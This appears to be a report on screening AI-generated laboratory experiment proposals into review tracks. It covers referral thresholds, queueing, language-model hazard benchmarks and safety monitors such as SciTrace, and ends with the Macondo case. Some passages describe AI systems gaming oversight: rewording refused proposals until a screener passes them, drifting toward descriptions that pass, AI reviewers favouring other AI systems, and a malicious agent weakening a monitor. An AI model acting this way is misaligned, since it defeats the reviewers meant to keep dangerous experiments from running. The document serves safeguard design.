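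The total number of misses depends only on the product of the stages' sensitivities, so a weak screener and an equally weak committee lead to the same total, but they need different fixes. Improving the weakest stage prevents the most misses. Raising the expedited reviewer's sensitivity from 90% to 98% prevents about seven, while raising that of either other stage from 95% to 98% prevents fewer than three.

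The reviewer may be the weak stage, because people who search images for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but they were much more inclined to answer that no target was there. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Immediate feedback made the bias stronger, perhaps because it mostly confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

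In the example, one in 54 of the proposals the expedited reviewer sees is hazardous. If rarity alone cut the reviewer's sensitivity to 70%, the system would miss about 37 hazardous proposals, well above the strict screener's 24. The committee's sensitivity should fall less, since about one in seven of the proposals it sees is hazardous. However, reading a protocol is quite different from searching an X-ray, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect of rarity.

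Fatigue could also cause a reviewer to miss hazards. One person would have to read about 20 proposals every working day, which would take ten hours at half an hour each. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as varying with accumulated workload, so the software accounts for how much a person has already done before it refers another case.

The arithmetic also holds only if each stage's accuracy applies to the proposals that reach it. *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms* warns against treating the accuracies of successive tests as independent. Flagged proposals tend to look dangerous, so a reviewer may catch more of the hazardous ones than a test on a random sample would suggest, but may also struggle to dismiss the harmless ones. If the reviewer sent 30% of the harmless flagged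 proposals on to the committee, the committee would receive almost 1,600 proposals.

### When is a referral worth its cost?

A screener that gives each proposal a risk score needs a threshold for referral. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's standard approach, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. The screener's choice is closer to a doctor's choice between ruling out a disease and ordering a test. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer also defined a "test threshold", the probability at which a doctor is indifferent between those two options.

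For a proposal, let:

- *p* be the probability that it causes harm if it runs unchanged
- *d* be the chance that review prevents the harm
- *L* be the size of the loss
- *c* be the cost of review, including delay

Clearing the proposal has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Referring it costs *c*, plus the harm that review fails to prevent, *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Referral is therefore the cheaper choice when

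*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

With *c* = $1,000 and *d* = 0.9, the thresholds are:

| Loss if the harm occurs | Refer if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.11, or one in nine |
| $1 million | 0.0011, or one in 900 |
| $1 billion | 0.0000011, or about one in a million |

A single threshold for all proposals would be a mistake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining a $10,000 instrument does not justify a $1,000 review, but the same chance of a billion-dollar accident does.

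The formula can also show whether the exempt track is too large. Reviewing all 94,910 exempt proposals at $1,000 each would cost about $95 million and catch 4.5 of the five hazardous ones, or $21 million per catch. If a typical missed hazard would cost less than that, the institution is right to leave the exempt proposals unreviewed. Reviewing the 5,090 flagged proposals costs only about $60,000 per catch. Both figures assume that every hazardous proposal would cause harm if it ran. If only one in ten would, preventing each harm would cost ten times as much.

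The cost of false referrals is part of *c*, and it is easy to underestimate. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* lists staff salaries, researchers' time and the harm to public health from delayed studies. During the Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization's ethics committee took an average of 18.8 working days for full review and still took 14 for expedited review, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. If the 500 harmless proposals that reach the committee in the example were each delayed by the 4.8-day difference, the total delay would be 2,400 working days. Starting a study late may lead to deaths if the treatment turns out to work, and in that case *c* is far more than $1,000.

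Changing the threshold cannot reduce both missed hazards and false alarms at once. In medical triage, *AcuityBench* (2026) found that the language model least likely to underestimate urgency was relatively likely to overestimate it, while another model showed the opposite pattern.

### Catastrophic hazards need fixed rules

A probability of one in a million is too small to estimate from ordinary records. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm was below the $1 billion threshold, an institution would need about 2.7 million comparable experiments with no harm. At 100,000 experiments a year, that would take 27 years. The experiments would also have to be similar in the ways that make an accident possible, and work on a new pathogen has few precedents. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* notes that even existing laboratories have incomplete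 records of what they do and how often they fail.

Experts can build a model instead, but their estimates may differ enormously. *Gain-of-Function Research* recounts a dispute over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year. Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the disputed influenza experiments, factored in his own laboratory's precautions and estimated one pandemic in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. If a year of work counts as one proposal, the $1 billion threshold lies between them, so the formula would require review under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but not under Fouchier's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a later assessment for the US government still gave a fifty-fold range, from 0.002% to 0.1%,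 for the annual probability of an accidental pandemic from such research in the United States.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identify a deeper problem. An estimate of one in a billion holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total probability is then

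(0.999 × one in a billion) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ one in a million.

Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of that possibility, since Ord and colleagues cite work suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. At 1%, the probability of catastrophe would be about one in 100,000, roughly nine times the $1 billion threshold, yet a screener that reported one in a billion would have cleared the proposal.

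This reasoning applies only to work with a plausible route to catastrophe, so it would not send every proposal to the committee. For a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is about one in a billion, and nobody could prove that any biology experiment was safer than that. But a mistaken safety assessment does not make every experiment dangerous. If a reviewer has overlooked something about a fluorescent protein in a harmless strain of *E. coli*, the chance of a pandemic is still far below one in a thousand.

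An escalation rule picks out such work by its features, so nobody has to estimate *p*. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* suggests four features that should together trigger closer scrutiny of work with a pathogen:

- It spreads efficiently between people, or probably would.
- It causes serious disease.
- The population has no existing immunity that would limit it.
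- It differs genetically from the pathogens now in circulation.

Suppose ten of the 100 hazardous proposals each year could cause a catastrophe. In the three-stage system, about two of them would run. A rule that sent all ten straight to the committee would reduce this to one every two years, assuming the committee still caught 95% of hazardous proposals. If the rule also referred 100 harmless proposals, the committee's workload would rise by about a sixth. For risks of this size, even one miss every two years is too many, and a second, independent review could reduce this further.

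Such rules cover only the dangers their writers foresaw, and someone still has to judge whether a new virus would probably spread between people. If that is unknown, a cautious committee would treat the proposal as matching the rule, much as novel agents without a risk group go to the agency under NIH's draft.

Another reason to distrust the formula for catastrophes is that many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid one. If all 100,000 proposals fell just below the review threshold for a $1 billion accident, the chance of at least one such accident in the year would be about one in ten. Under the formula, none of them would be reviewed, because reviewing them all would cost $100 million, slightly more than the expected loss that review would prevent.

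### When referrals outrun the committee

A queue can become very long before the committee reaches its capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard result from queueing theory to people who check AI output. The average wait is proportional to ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of reviewers' capacity in use.

Suppose the committee can review 650 proposals a year. The 585 in the example use 90% of its capacity, so the factor is 9. If submissions rise by 10%, the committee uses 99% of its capacity and the factor is 99, so the wait eventually becomes 11 times as long. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that reviewers work continuously, so it only roughly fits a committee that meets monthly. Large batches of machine-generated proposals would make the waits longer.

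If submissions rose tenfold, the committee would receive about 5,850 cases in a year and finish 650. A proposal that joined the end of that queue would wait eight years.

The pressure to refer fewer cases is then defensible, because every extra referral delays all the cases behind it, which raises *c* and therefore the threshold. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also treats the cost of sending a case to a busy expert as dependent on the state of the queue. If *c* rose to $5,000, the threshold for a $1 million loss would rise from one in 900 to one in 180.

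Bartolucci and Vivo derive a threshold of the same form, θ / (κ*K*), where θ is the cost of reviewers' time under congestion, κ is how quickly checking removes risk, and *K* is the loss from an error. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, so reviewers have more to check, the queue lengthens, and the best threshold rises from a probability of 0.11 to 0.33. Reviewers then approve, without checking, drafts that they would have checked when risky ones were rarer. This result is theoretical, but it doesn't depend on reviewers being lazy or biased.

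A fixed number of committee places has a similar effect. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) reports that when capacity for flagged cases is fixed, the best threshold generally changes with the total number of cases. The strict screener refers 580 of 100,000 proposals and misses 20 hazardous ones. If submissions double and the committee still has room for only 580, the screener has to raise its threshold again. Assuming that its risk scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmless and hazardous proposals, it would miss about 57 of the 200 hazardous proposals, almost three times as many as before.

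The committee could read faster to keep up, but *d* would probably fall. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a study of patent examiners who got less time per application when they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

The US standards agency NIST became overloaded and narrowed what it examines in its database of software vulnerabilities. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST analysed nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear its backlog. In April 2026 it began to prioritise vulnerabilities that meet certain criteria, and it moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST acknowledges that the criteria may miss some high-impact cases and lets users request an analysis by email. It had always prioritised vulnerabilities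 in a catalogue of those that attackers already exploit, which works like an escalation rule. An experiment committee could also disclose what its criteria may miss and accept requests for review, but any experiment it did not review would still run, whereas a vulnerability that NIST does not analyse stays on a public list.

A better approach is to choose the threshold and the number of reviewers together. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) models software triage this way and calculates the staff required from the number of arrivals, the share the filter passes on and the speed of the reviewers. An institution that cannot afford those reviewers would then know it has to limit submissions or accept more risk.

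### Limiting submissions

A higher threshold lets proposals that exceed the committee's capacity run without its review, while a cap on submissions makes them wait. Suppose the institution in the last example had accepted only 100,000 of the 200,000 proposals. The screener would have missed 20 hazardous proposals instead of 57, but the cap would have delayed about 99,900 harmless ones. The cap is safer, but if most of the work is valuable, the delay could be a very large loss.

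Caps also last longer than one-off reductions when submissions keep growing. Naito assumes that the load on reviewers grows by a constant percentage each year. At 30% a year and with fixed capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by 11.4 years. The first screener in the worked example makes nearly that cut. If submissions doubled every year, the same cut would delay overload by only 4.3 years. Slowing the growth does more. Halving a 30% growth rate nearly doubles the time left before overload, and a cap can hold the number of submissions constant.

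According to Naito, patent applicants filed fewer claims after the European Patent Office began charging for extra ones, but kept the breadth of their protection. Proposers could similarly put more into each proposal if a committee limited the number they may submit. The committee could instead limit the total hours of review each laboratory may use, so that a large campaign would use more of the allowance than a single experiment. Checking identities also matters, because a proposer could otherwise open more accounts.

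Naito tested a fuller scheme, with prices for complex submissions and a cap on reviewers' hours, in simulations based on assumed growth rates. The scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers and better tools. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if submitters learned to evade the scheme within about six years.

Penalties for careless submissions can also reduce the load. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who post a paper with unchecked language-model output on the research-paper server arXiv now risk a year's suspension. A laboratory could likewise lose access to the lighter tracks if its AI system invented safety data. People would then have a reason to read the system's proposals before submitting them, and some of the worst might never reach the screener.

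## Can software decide which track a proposal takes?

The worked example in the previous section assumed a screener that catches 95% of hazardous proposals. Nobody appears to have measured the catch rate of software that sorts laboratory experiments. In the closest published test, a prototype at a Texas university predicted the right review category for 69% of human-subjects studies. Software can apply fixed rules consistently, and language models recognise many laboratory hazards, but there is little evidence on how often a model would put a dangerous experiment on the exempt track.

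### The parts of a screener

An automated screener could have five parts, which work in this order:

1. A structured submission gives the materials, quantities, procedures, equipment and any earlier experiments in separate fields. The software returns a form that has gaps.
2. Fixed escalation rules look for features that always require heavier review, such as a controlled chemical or a microbe with no risk group.
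3. A model or simulation estimates the risk of whatever the rules have not already sent to the committee.
4. The screener abstains if the estimate is too uncertain, which means that a person decides instead.
5. The software assigns the remaining proposals to a track.

The rules come before the estimate so that a model that wrongly rates a proposal as safe cannot override them. They can be elaborate. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) sets out a method based mainly on the exposure a procedure creates and less on the type of microbe. Software could apply such rules identically every time, but two laboratories might still describe the same procedure differently on the form.

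### One chemistry proposal, step by step

*Safe-SDL* (2026), which describes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, includes a case in which an AI planner wanted to add all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. Suppose the planner had to send this idea to a screener:

1. The form lists the reagents, the quantities, the reactor's cooling capacity and the rate of addition. If it said only "add catalyst", it would go back to the planner, because the danger lies in the rate.
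2. The rules compare the ingredients and the product with lists of controlled chemicals and explosives. ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, already makes similar checks. Nothing matches.
3. A simulation predicts that the temperature will spike to 300°C, which is more than the cooling can handle. Say the screener puts the chance of an accident at 30%.
4. Chemists know this type of reaction well, so the simulation is reasonably trustworthy and the screener does not abstain. With an unfamiliar reaction, it probably should.
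5. The reactor is in a sealed enclosure, and an accident would cost about $10,000. By the earlier threshold formula, review is worthwhile above a probability of one in nine, so the proposal goes to a chemist on the expedited track.

Software handled the original case without needing a chemist. It rejected the command and prompted the planner to try again, and the planner returned a version that added the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The new version passed the simulation and ran safely.

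If the screener estimated a 1% chance of an accident for the slower version, that version could take the exempt track. But if someone worked beside the reactor and an accident would cost $1 million, the threshold would be one in 900, and even the slower version would need a reviewer. The form therefore has to include where the reactor is and who is near it.

A complete form can still be wrong. *Safe-SDL* also describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected byproduct with the same mass as the target compound. The instrument could not tell them apart, so the system proceeded as if it had only the target and produced a complex mixture. A proposal for the next step would have listed the wrong starting material, and a screener that read only the form would not have caught the error.

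### Do language models recognise laboratory hazards?

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The models did fairly well on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o had the best score on the text-only ones, at 87%. They did worse when they had to read realistic laboratory scenarios and list the hazards themselves. The best score on that task was 68%, by GPT-4o-mini.

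The models averaged 70% on the most common hazards of a scenario but only 53% on the ways someone might do the work improperly. They also tended to focus on a few hazards that seemed serious and neglect others. GPT-4o-mini came first partly because it wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the reference answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, GPT-4o overtook it.

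These scores do not translate directly into a screener's sensitivity. A model that lists only two of a scenario's three hazards has probably still found enough to refer the proposal. But every scenario contained hazards, so a model that would also refer every harmless proposal could have scored just as highly. A useful test of triage would mix dangerous and harmless proposals in realistic proportions and count both missed dangerous proposals and unnecessary referrals.

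Giving a model more reference material does not reliably improve its performance. Zhou and colleagues found that retrieving outside documents often lowered models' scores, although further training on safety examples substantially improved the smaller models. An institution that connected its safety manual to a chatbot would need to test whether doing so helped.

The models in that study are now old. *LabOPBench* (2026) tested eight newer ones on a range of laboratory decisions and reports two scores per model for each task. The table gives the higher of the two:

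| Model | Experiment safety (21 items) | Experiment planning (46 items) | Experiment notes (14 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 50% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 55% | 87% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33% | 39% | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33% | 42% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31% | 48% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 43% | 64% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 25% | 25% | 58% |

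The two benchmarks test different things, so the newer models are not necessarily worse than the old ones. With only 21 safety items, each is worth almost five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87% on experiment notes and only 41% on safety, which suggests that skill at one laboratory task is a poor guide to how well a model recognises danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models that may do better.

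*LABSHIELD* (2026) comes closer to triage in that it tests hazard recognition and decisions across different levels of risk. But it is designed for machines that operate in the laboratory and must detect things like transparent glassware. A screener works earlier and has only a written description of the experiment.

### How do models compare with review staff?

The Texas prototype comes from the University of Texas at Arlington, whose IRB office handles about 700 submissions a year with three specialists and a half-time coordinator. According to Morningstar's *AI & IRB Administration*, the office began working with Microsoft and another company in December 2023 on software that would predict each study's review category. The five categories were exempt, expedited, full board and two "flex" categories for studies outside the federal rules. The software combined data from the submission system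 with an AI scan of the protocol, and staff wrote the conditions for each category.

After three rounds of development, the software was right 69% of the time. At that rate, it would put about 217 of the 700 annual submissions in the wrong category. The office mainly wanted the predictions for planning, such as spotting studies that might need a board meeting, so errors would have mattered much less than in a system that let exempt studies start at once.

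A single overall accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. At the Colorado campus described earlier, 61% of reviews were exempt, so a program that labelled everything exempt would have been right 61% of the time while catching no hazards. Morningstar doesn't report error rates by track, so it is unclear how many full-board studies the software called exempt. The answers used to check the software could also be wrong, since Hall and colleagues found that boards had exempted studies that needed review.

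One of the prototype's rules sent a study to the full board if the researcher ticked a box for "greater than minimal risk" and certain federal regulations applied. This rule is easy to automate, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the person who wants approval. If an AI proposed the study, its answer would need to be checked against the rest of the protocol.

Other evidence is thinner. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, found no published assessment of whether the custom chatbots sold or shared as IRB reviewers are valid or reliable. They describe a study in which researchers gave three chatbots ten IRB cases. The chatbots recognised vulnerable participants and conflicts of interest, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent, and the researchers did not evaluate the quality of the chatbots' answers.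 There appears to be no published comparison of how models and staff assign biosafety review levels.

Hosseini and colleagues accept that AI could help triage biosafety applications but argue that it cannot fully assess the risk. A precaution that suits one institution may be inadequate at another with different facilities, equipment and staff. They also worry that an AI reviewer might favour work proposed by other automated systems. They think a person should always make the final decision because oversight involves value judgements.

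That argument is strongest for decisions that involve values, such as whether a scientific benefit justifies a risk to the neighbours. It is weaker for checking whether a routine experiment fits a category a committee has already defined. The federal guidance on human-subjects research already lets an institution use a web form for clear exemptions. The local details Hosseini and colleagues want considered could be entered on the form, if someone verifies them.

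### Limits that the equipment enforces

*Safe-SDL* tries to make a bad judgement less dangerous by limiting what the equipment will do. It describes the laboratory's condition with a set of variables, *x*, such as temperatures, pressures and the positions of robot arms. It then defines a function *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside.

Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C. If its temperature is *T*, then *h* = 100 − *T*. A "control barrier function" limits how fast the system may approach the edge, according to the condition

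rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ × *h*,

where γ is a constant that the designers choose. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by up to 2°C per minute at 80°C, but by only 0.5°C per minute at 95°C. If the AI planner requests faster heating, the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

A second mechanism treats each physical operation like a database transaction. The software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and checks the result against the limits. It then runs the operation while monitoring the sensors, and confirms that the outcome matches the plan. If a check fails, the software stops the process.

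The mathematics guarantees that the reactor stays within its limits if the sensors and the reactor model are accurate and the heating and cooling respond quickly enough. It does not show that 100°C was the right limit. The practical evidence is mostly case studies like the catalyst example, which cannot provide a miss rate. *Safe-SDL* defines measures that laboratories should track, including the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags, but defining these measures does not show that a system performs well on them.

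Enforced limits could still help with triage, because a committee might let more experiments take a lighter track if the equipment cannot exceed a safe temperature. They work best for hazards that a sensor can measure in time, and no sensor in the reactor or incubator detects whether a modified virus has become more transmissible.

### Risks that build up across steps

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that checks the work of AI research agents for harmful sequences of individually routine steps. The agent's work passes through four stages: developing an idea, planning the experiment, writing it up and reviewing it. At each stage, a language model receives all the earlier warnings and assigns one of five risk levels, from safe to blocked. The overall level is the highest so far, and certain pairs of warnings raise it further.

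A second check examines every request to use a tool, such as a database or a simulator, alongside the agent's previous requests. It computes a score,

*s* = 0.4*H* + 0.4*C* + *T*.

*H* is 1 if the research request is harmful and 0 otherwise. *C* is 1 if the sequence of requests is dangerous and 0 otherwise. *T* is 0 if the individual request looks safe, 0.1 if it looks uncertain and 0.2 if it looks unsafe. The system blocks a request that scores above 0.5, changes one that scores 0.4 or 0.5, and allows anything lower.

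Swaminathan and colleagues measured the results with four language models and compared their system with an earlier one, SafeScientist, which checks each stage separately:

| | No added safety | SafeScientist | SciTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk research tasks rejected | 0–2% | 85–90% | 92–95% |
| Safe tool use | 39–46% | 76–81% | 91–95% |

They also found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every tool request but the whole sequence was unsafe. Their system flagged 63 of these, or 79% (95% confidence interval about 69% to 86%). Removing the score's weight on dangerous sequences lowered safe tool use from 92.5% to 86.0% with one of the models. Looking at the whole history clearly helped on this benchmark.

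When a malicious agent joined the discussion, the system became much less reliable, rejecting only 69% of tasks with one model and 74% with another.

The scoring formula is also better suited to detecting misuse than to detecting honest mistakes that could cause laboratory accidents. The catalyst experiment had a harmless purpose and did not depend on a dangerous sequence, so *H* and *C* would both be 0. Even if the model rated the request itself as unsafe, the score would be only 0.2 and the tool check would allow it. The system would have to catch the danger in its separate review of each stage.

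False referrals are harder to judge, because the 240 research tasks were all high-risk. In one case that Swaminathan and colleagues count as a success, an agent looked up the genome of a drug-resistant bacterium, searched for resistance genes and asked for a prediction of a protein's structure. The system made the agent switch to a harmless strain of *E. coli*. But the stated aim was to design new treatments, and microbiologists do this sort of computer work routinely. A biosafety reviewer might well have called the intervention a false referral.

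GPT-4o rated the safety of the outcomes, so the 79% is the share of the sequences it rated unsafe that another AI system caught. GPT-4o's scores matched people's judgements less closely in physics and materials science than in biology and chemistry. Before the 79% could be used as a screener's sensitivity, experts would have to label the sequences, and the set would have to include harmless ones.

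### Estimating the probability of harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail that could fill the third place in the screener. The guardrail is a "non-agentic" AI, which answers questions about the world but has no goals of its own. Before an AI agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

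The model is supposed to consider several theories that fit the evidence and weigh their predictions, so that it does not rely on a single explanation. Suppose one theory of a reaction has a 90% chance of being right and implies a one-in-10,000 risk of an accident, while a rival theory has a 10% chance and implies a risk of one in 20. The combined probability is

(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.005, or about one in 200.

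Almost all of that comes from the less likely theory. If the possible loss were $1 million, the proposal would need review, even though it would have been cleared under the favoured theory alone.

A non-agentic screener should have no reason to help the proposer get approval. If developers can build one, it would address the worry that AI reviewers favour other AI systems. But the 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not test the guardrail on laboratory proposals.

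To assign tracks, the guardrail would need more than a single blocking threshold:

- It needs a definition of harm that specifies who might be hurt and over what period.
- It needs the size of the possible loss, because the threshold formula depends on it.
- It has to estimate how much a reviewer could help. One chemist can correct an addition rate, while a dispute over whether a risk is worth taking may need the whole committee.
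- Someone has to check its probabilities against outcomes. For every 1,000 proposals to which it gives a 1% chance of harm, about ten should cause harm if they run unchanged.

The last condition can be met for broken glassware and minor spills, which happen often enough to count, but not for catastrophes. This limit is another reason to keep the fixed escalation rules ahead of the estimate.

### When should a screener abstain?

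One simple design grades hazards from 0 (harmless) to 3 (high risk) and sends any grade with low confidence to a person. How well this works depends on what counts as low confidence. A model can be confident and wrong, in which case the grade would not go to a person. The four grades also have to cover very different dangers, such as an infectious virus and a toxic metal, that have no common scale. Nobody seems to have published error rates for such a scheme on laboratory proposals.

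If the model gives a range of probabilities, the screener can abstain whenever the range includes the review threshold. With a threshold of one in 900, it would clear a proposal whose risk range ran from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. It would refer a proposal to a person if the range ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

A method called **conformal risk control** can set the cut-off from data instead of relying on the model's own confidence. To limit the share of hazardous proposals that the screener misses to α, an institution would:

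1. Collect *n* hazardous proposals that experts have labelled and that nobody used to build the screener.
2. Have the screener score each of them.
3. Choose the highest referral threshold at which the number missed, *k*, satisfies (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 labelled hazards and a limit of 5%, the screener may miss at most four of them, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%, where the added 1s account for the new proposal. The chance that it misses the next hazardous proposal is then at most 5%, provided that the proposal comes from the same source as the labelled ones. This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are not accurate probabilities, but poor scores require a very low threshold, so the screener refers many harmless proposals.

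Collecting the labelled hazardous cases takes a lot of expert time. For a limit of 5%, the institution needs at least 19, and with only 19 the screener must catch every one. For 1%, it needs at least 99. If only one proposal in 1,000 is hazardous, as in the earlier example, experts would have to read about 99,000 proposals to find 99 hazards. They could write hazardous proposals themselves, but the guarantee would then apply to proposals like theirs, which may be easier to recognise.

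The 5% limit is also an average across all types of hazard. If four of the 99 labelled hazards involved an unusual type of toxin and the screener missed only those four, it would meet the limit while missing every known example of that type. Separate limits for each type would fix this, but each would need its own set of labelled cases.

The guarantee no longer applies if the AI system revises its proposals after they are refused. The labelled cases were first drafts, but a hazardous experiment that finally runs may have been rewritten until the screener missed it. Suppose the screener has a 5% chance of missing a hazardous proposal, and the system rewrites the text and tries again after each refusal. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions got through would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, since a program that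 keeps whatever wording gains approval would have the same effect.

The planner in the catalyst example also made a second attempt, but it changed the addition rate and made the reaction safer. A screener should therefore compare each resubmission with the version it refused, and send it to a person if the wording has changed but the experiment has not. Even when proposals change for honest reasons, such as an upgrade of the AI system, the institution needs new labelled cases before it can rely on the old threshold.

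### Would the same experiment get the same answer twice?

Rewording a proposal matters less if the screener gives consistent answers. Researchers could measure consistency by submitting the same proposals several times, both unchanged and reworded, and counting how often the track changed.

In a related test, Fukataki (2024) measured how accurately and reproducibly GPT-4 and GPT-4o reviewed Japanese clinical research protocols and consent forms, but did not ask the models to choose a track.

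An institution could have the screener read three differently worded versions of each proposal and refer the proposal if it flags any of them. This would catch some hazards that a single reading would miss, but probably far fewer than three independent readers would, because the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes. It would also increase false referrals. If each reading wrongly flagged 5% of harmless proposals and the errors were independent, three readings would flag about 14%. In the example with 100,000 proposals, the expedited reviewer would receive about 14,000 harmless ones instead of 5,000.

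## Where would the errors concentrate?

Dubin and colleagues observed that, for medical devices, a large low-risk track can account for most of the serious failures even when its failure rate is low. The exempt track for AI-generated experiments would probably follow the same pattern, and few people would look for failures there, but this is an inference.

Errors would probably also gather in five narrower places:

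| Place | Observed elsewhere | Inferred for AI-generated experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | A US agency excused a deepwater oil well from individual analysis under a category older than most deepwater drilling | Categories would keep exempting a type of work after it had become riskier |
| Unfamiliar proposals | DNA-screening software missed toxins that AI had redesigned | Screeners would do worst on experiments unlike those they were built for |
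| Families of variants | Language models repeat their own ideas and share one another's mistakes | One misjudgement could clear thousands of proposals |
| The boundary between tracks | Welfare scores in Colombia bunched at the cut-off once officials knew the formula | AI systems would drift towards descriptions that pass |
| The flagged queue | People miss more targets when targets are rare | Reviewers would clear some hazards that the screener had caught |

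### Categories drawn too broadly

On April 20, 2010, an explosion at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and started the largest oil spill in US history. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan under a categorical exclusion, the closest equivalent in US environmental law to an exempt track.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they do or permit. An action that may have significant effects needs an environmental impact statement, with a draft for public comment. An agency that is unsure can write a shorter environmental assessment first. If the agency has found that a type of action normally has no significant effects, actions of that type need neither document. Even then, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's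 *Categorical Exclusion Reviews*, staff must consider "extraordinary circumstances" that could make the effects of a particular action significant.

MMS had reviewed drilling in the Gulf several times before BP's plan arrived. Alexander (2011), in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, traced those reviews for Congress, along with the spills they considered:

| Date | Review | Size of spill it worked with |
|---|---|---|
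| April 2007 | Impact statement for the national five-year leasing programme | 1,500 barrels from a platform |
| April 2007 | Impact statement for 11 lease sales in the Gulf | 4,600 barrels |
| October 2007 | Assessment of the lease sale that included the Macondo site | No new figure; it relied on the second statement |
| Spring 2009 | Categorical exclusion for BP's exploration plan | None |

The second statement put the chance of a spill above 10,000 barrels over 40 years at more than 99%, but the largest spill MMS modelled was 4,600 barrels. BP's plan estimated that a blowout could release 162,000 barrels a day. About 4.1 million barrels entered the Gulf, nearly 900 times the largest spill MMS had modelled.

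The proposal contained the warning, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) explains how the environmental review missed it. The council, a White House office that guides agencies on environmental review, found that MMS's environmental staff had checked the plan's effects on fixed features such as marine sanctuaries and shipwrecks but had not analysed a spill from this well, because the lease-sale reviews had already covered spills. Another MMS office compared BP's estimate with the company's clean-up capacity, but the environmental documents did not mention this. MMS then applied a second exclusion to each of four drilling permits. It approved the last on April 15, 2010, the day BP submitted it and five days before the explosion.

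The earlier reviews had also left out inconvenient evidence. In 1979 the Mexican well Ixtoc I blew out and leaked for nine months. MMS discussed the damage but omitted the spill from its probability estimates because it had happened outside US waters. In 2000 an MMS assessment warned that stopping a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days and recommended further studies, but the agency decided that none was urgent enough to hold up drilling.

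The exclusions dated from 1981 and 1986, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. Companies drilled 3,754 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water between 1974 and 2010, most of them after 1986. Macondo was in nearly 5,000 feet. The exclusion for exploration plans did not apply to "relatively untested deepwater" or to "new or unusual technology", but it set no depth at which water counted as untested. Lopez, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, argues that Macondo clearly met the exception. Lopez also quotes an MMS strategy under which areas would eventually stop counting as untested as assessments continued.

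MMS justified some of its exclusions by citing hundreds of earlier assessments, none of which had found a need for a full impact statement. Those assessments were forecasts, not a record of safe outcomes, so if they all underestimated large spills in the same way, hundreds of them would be no more reassuring than one.

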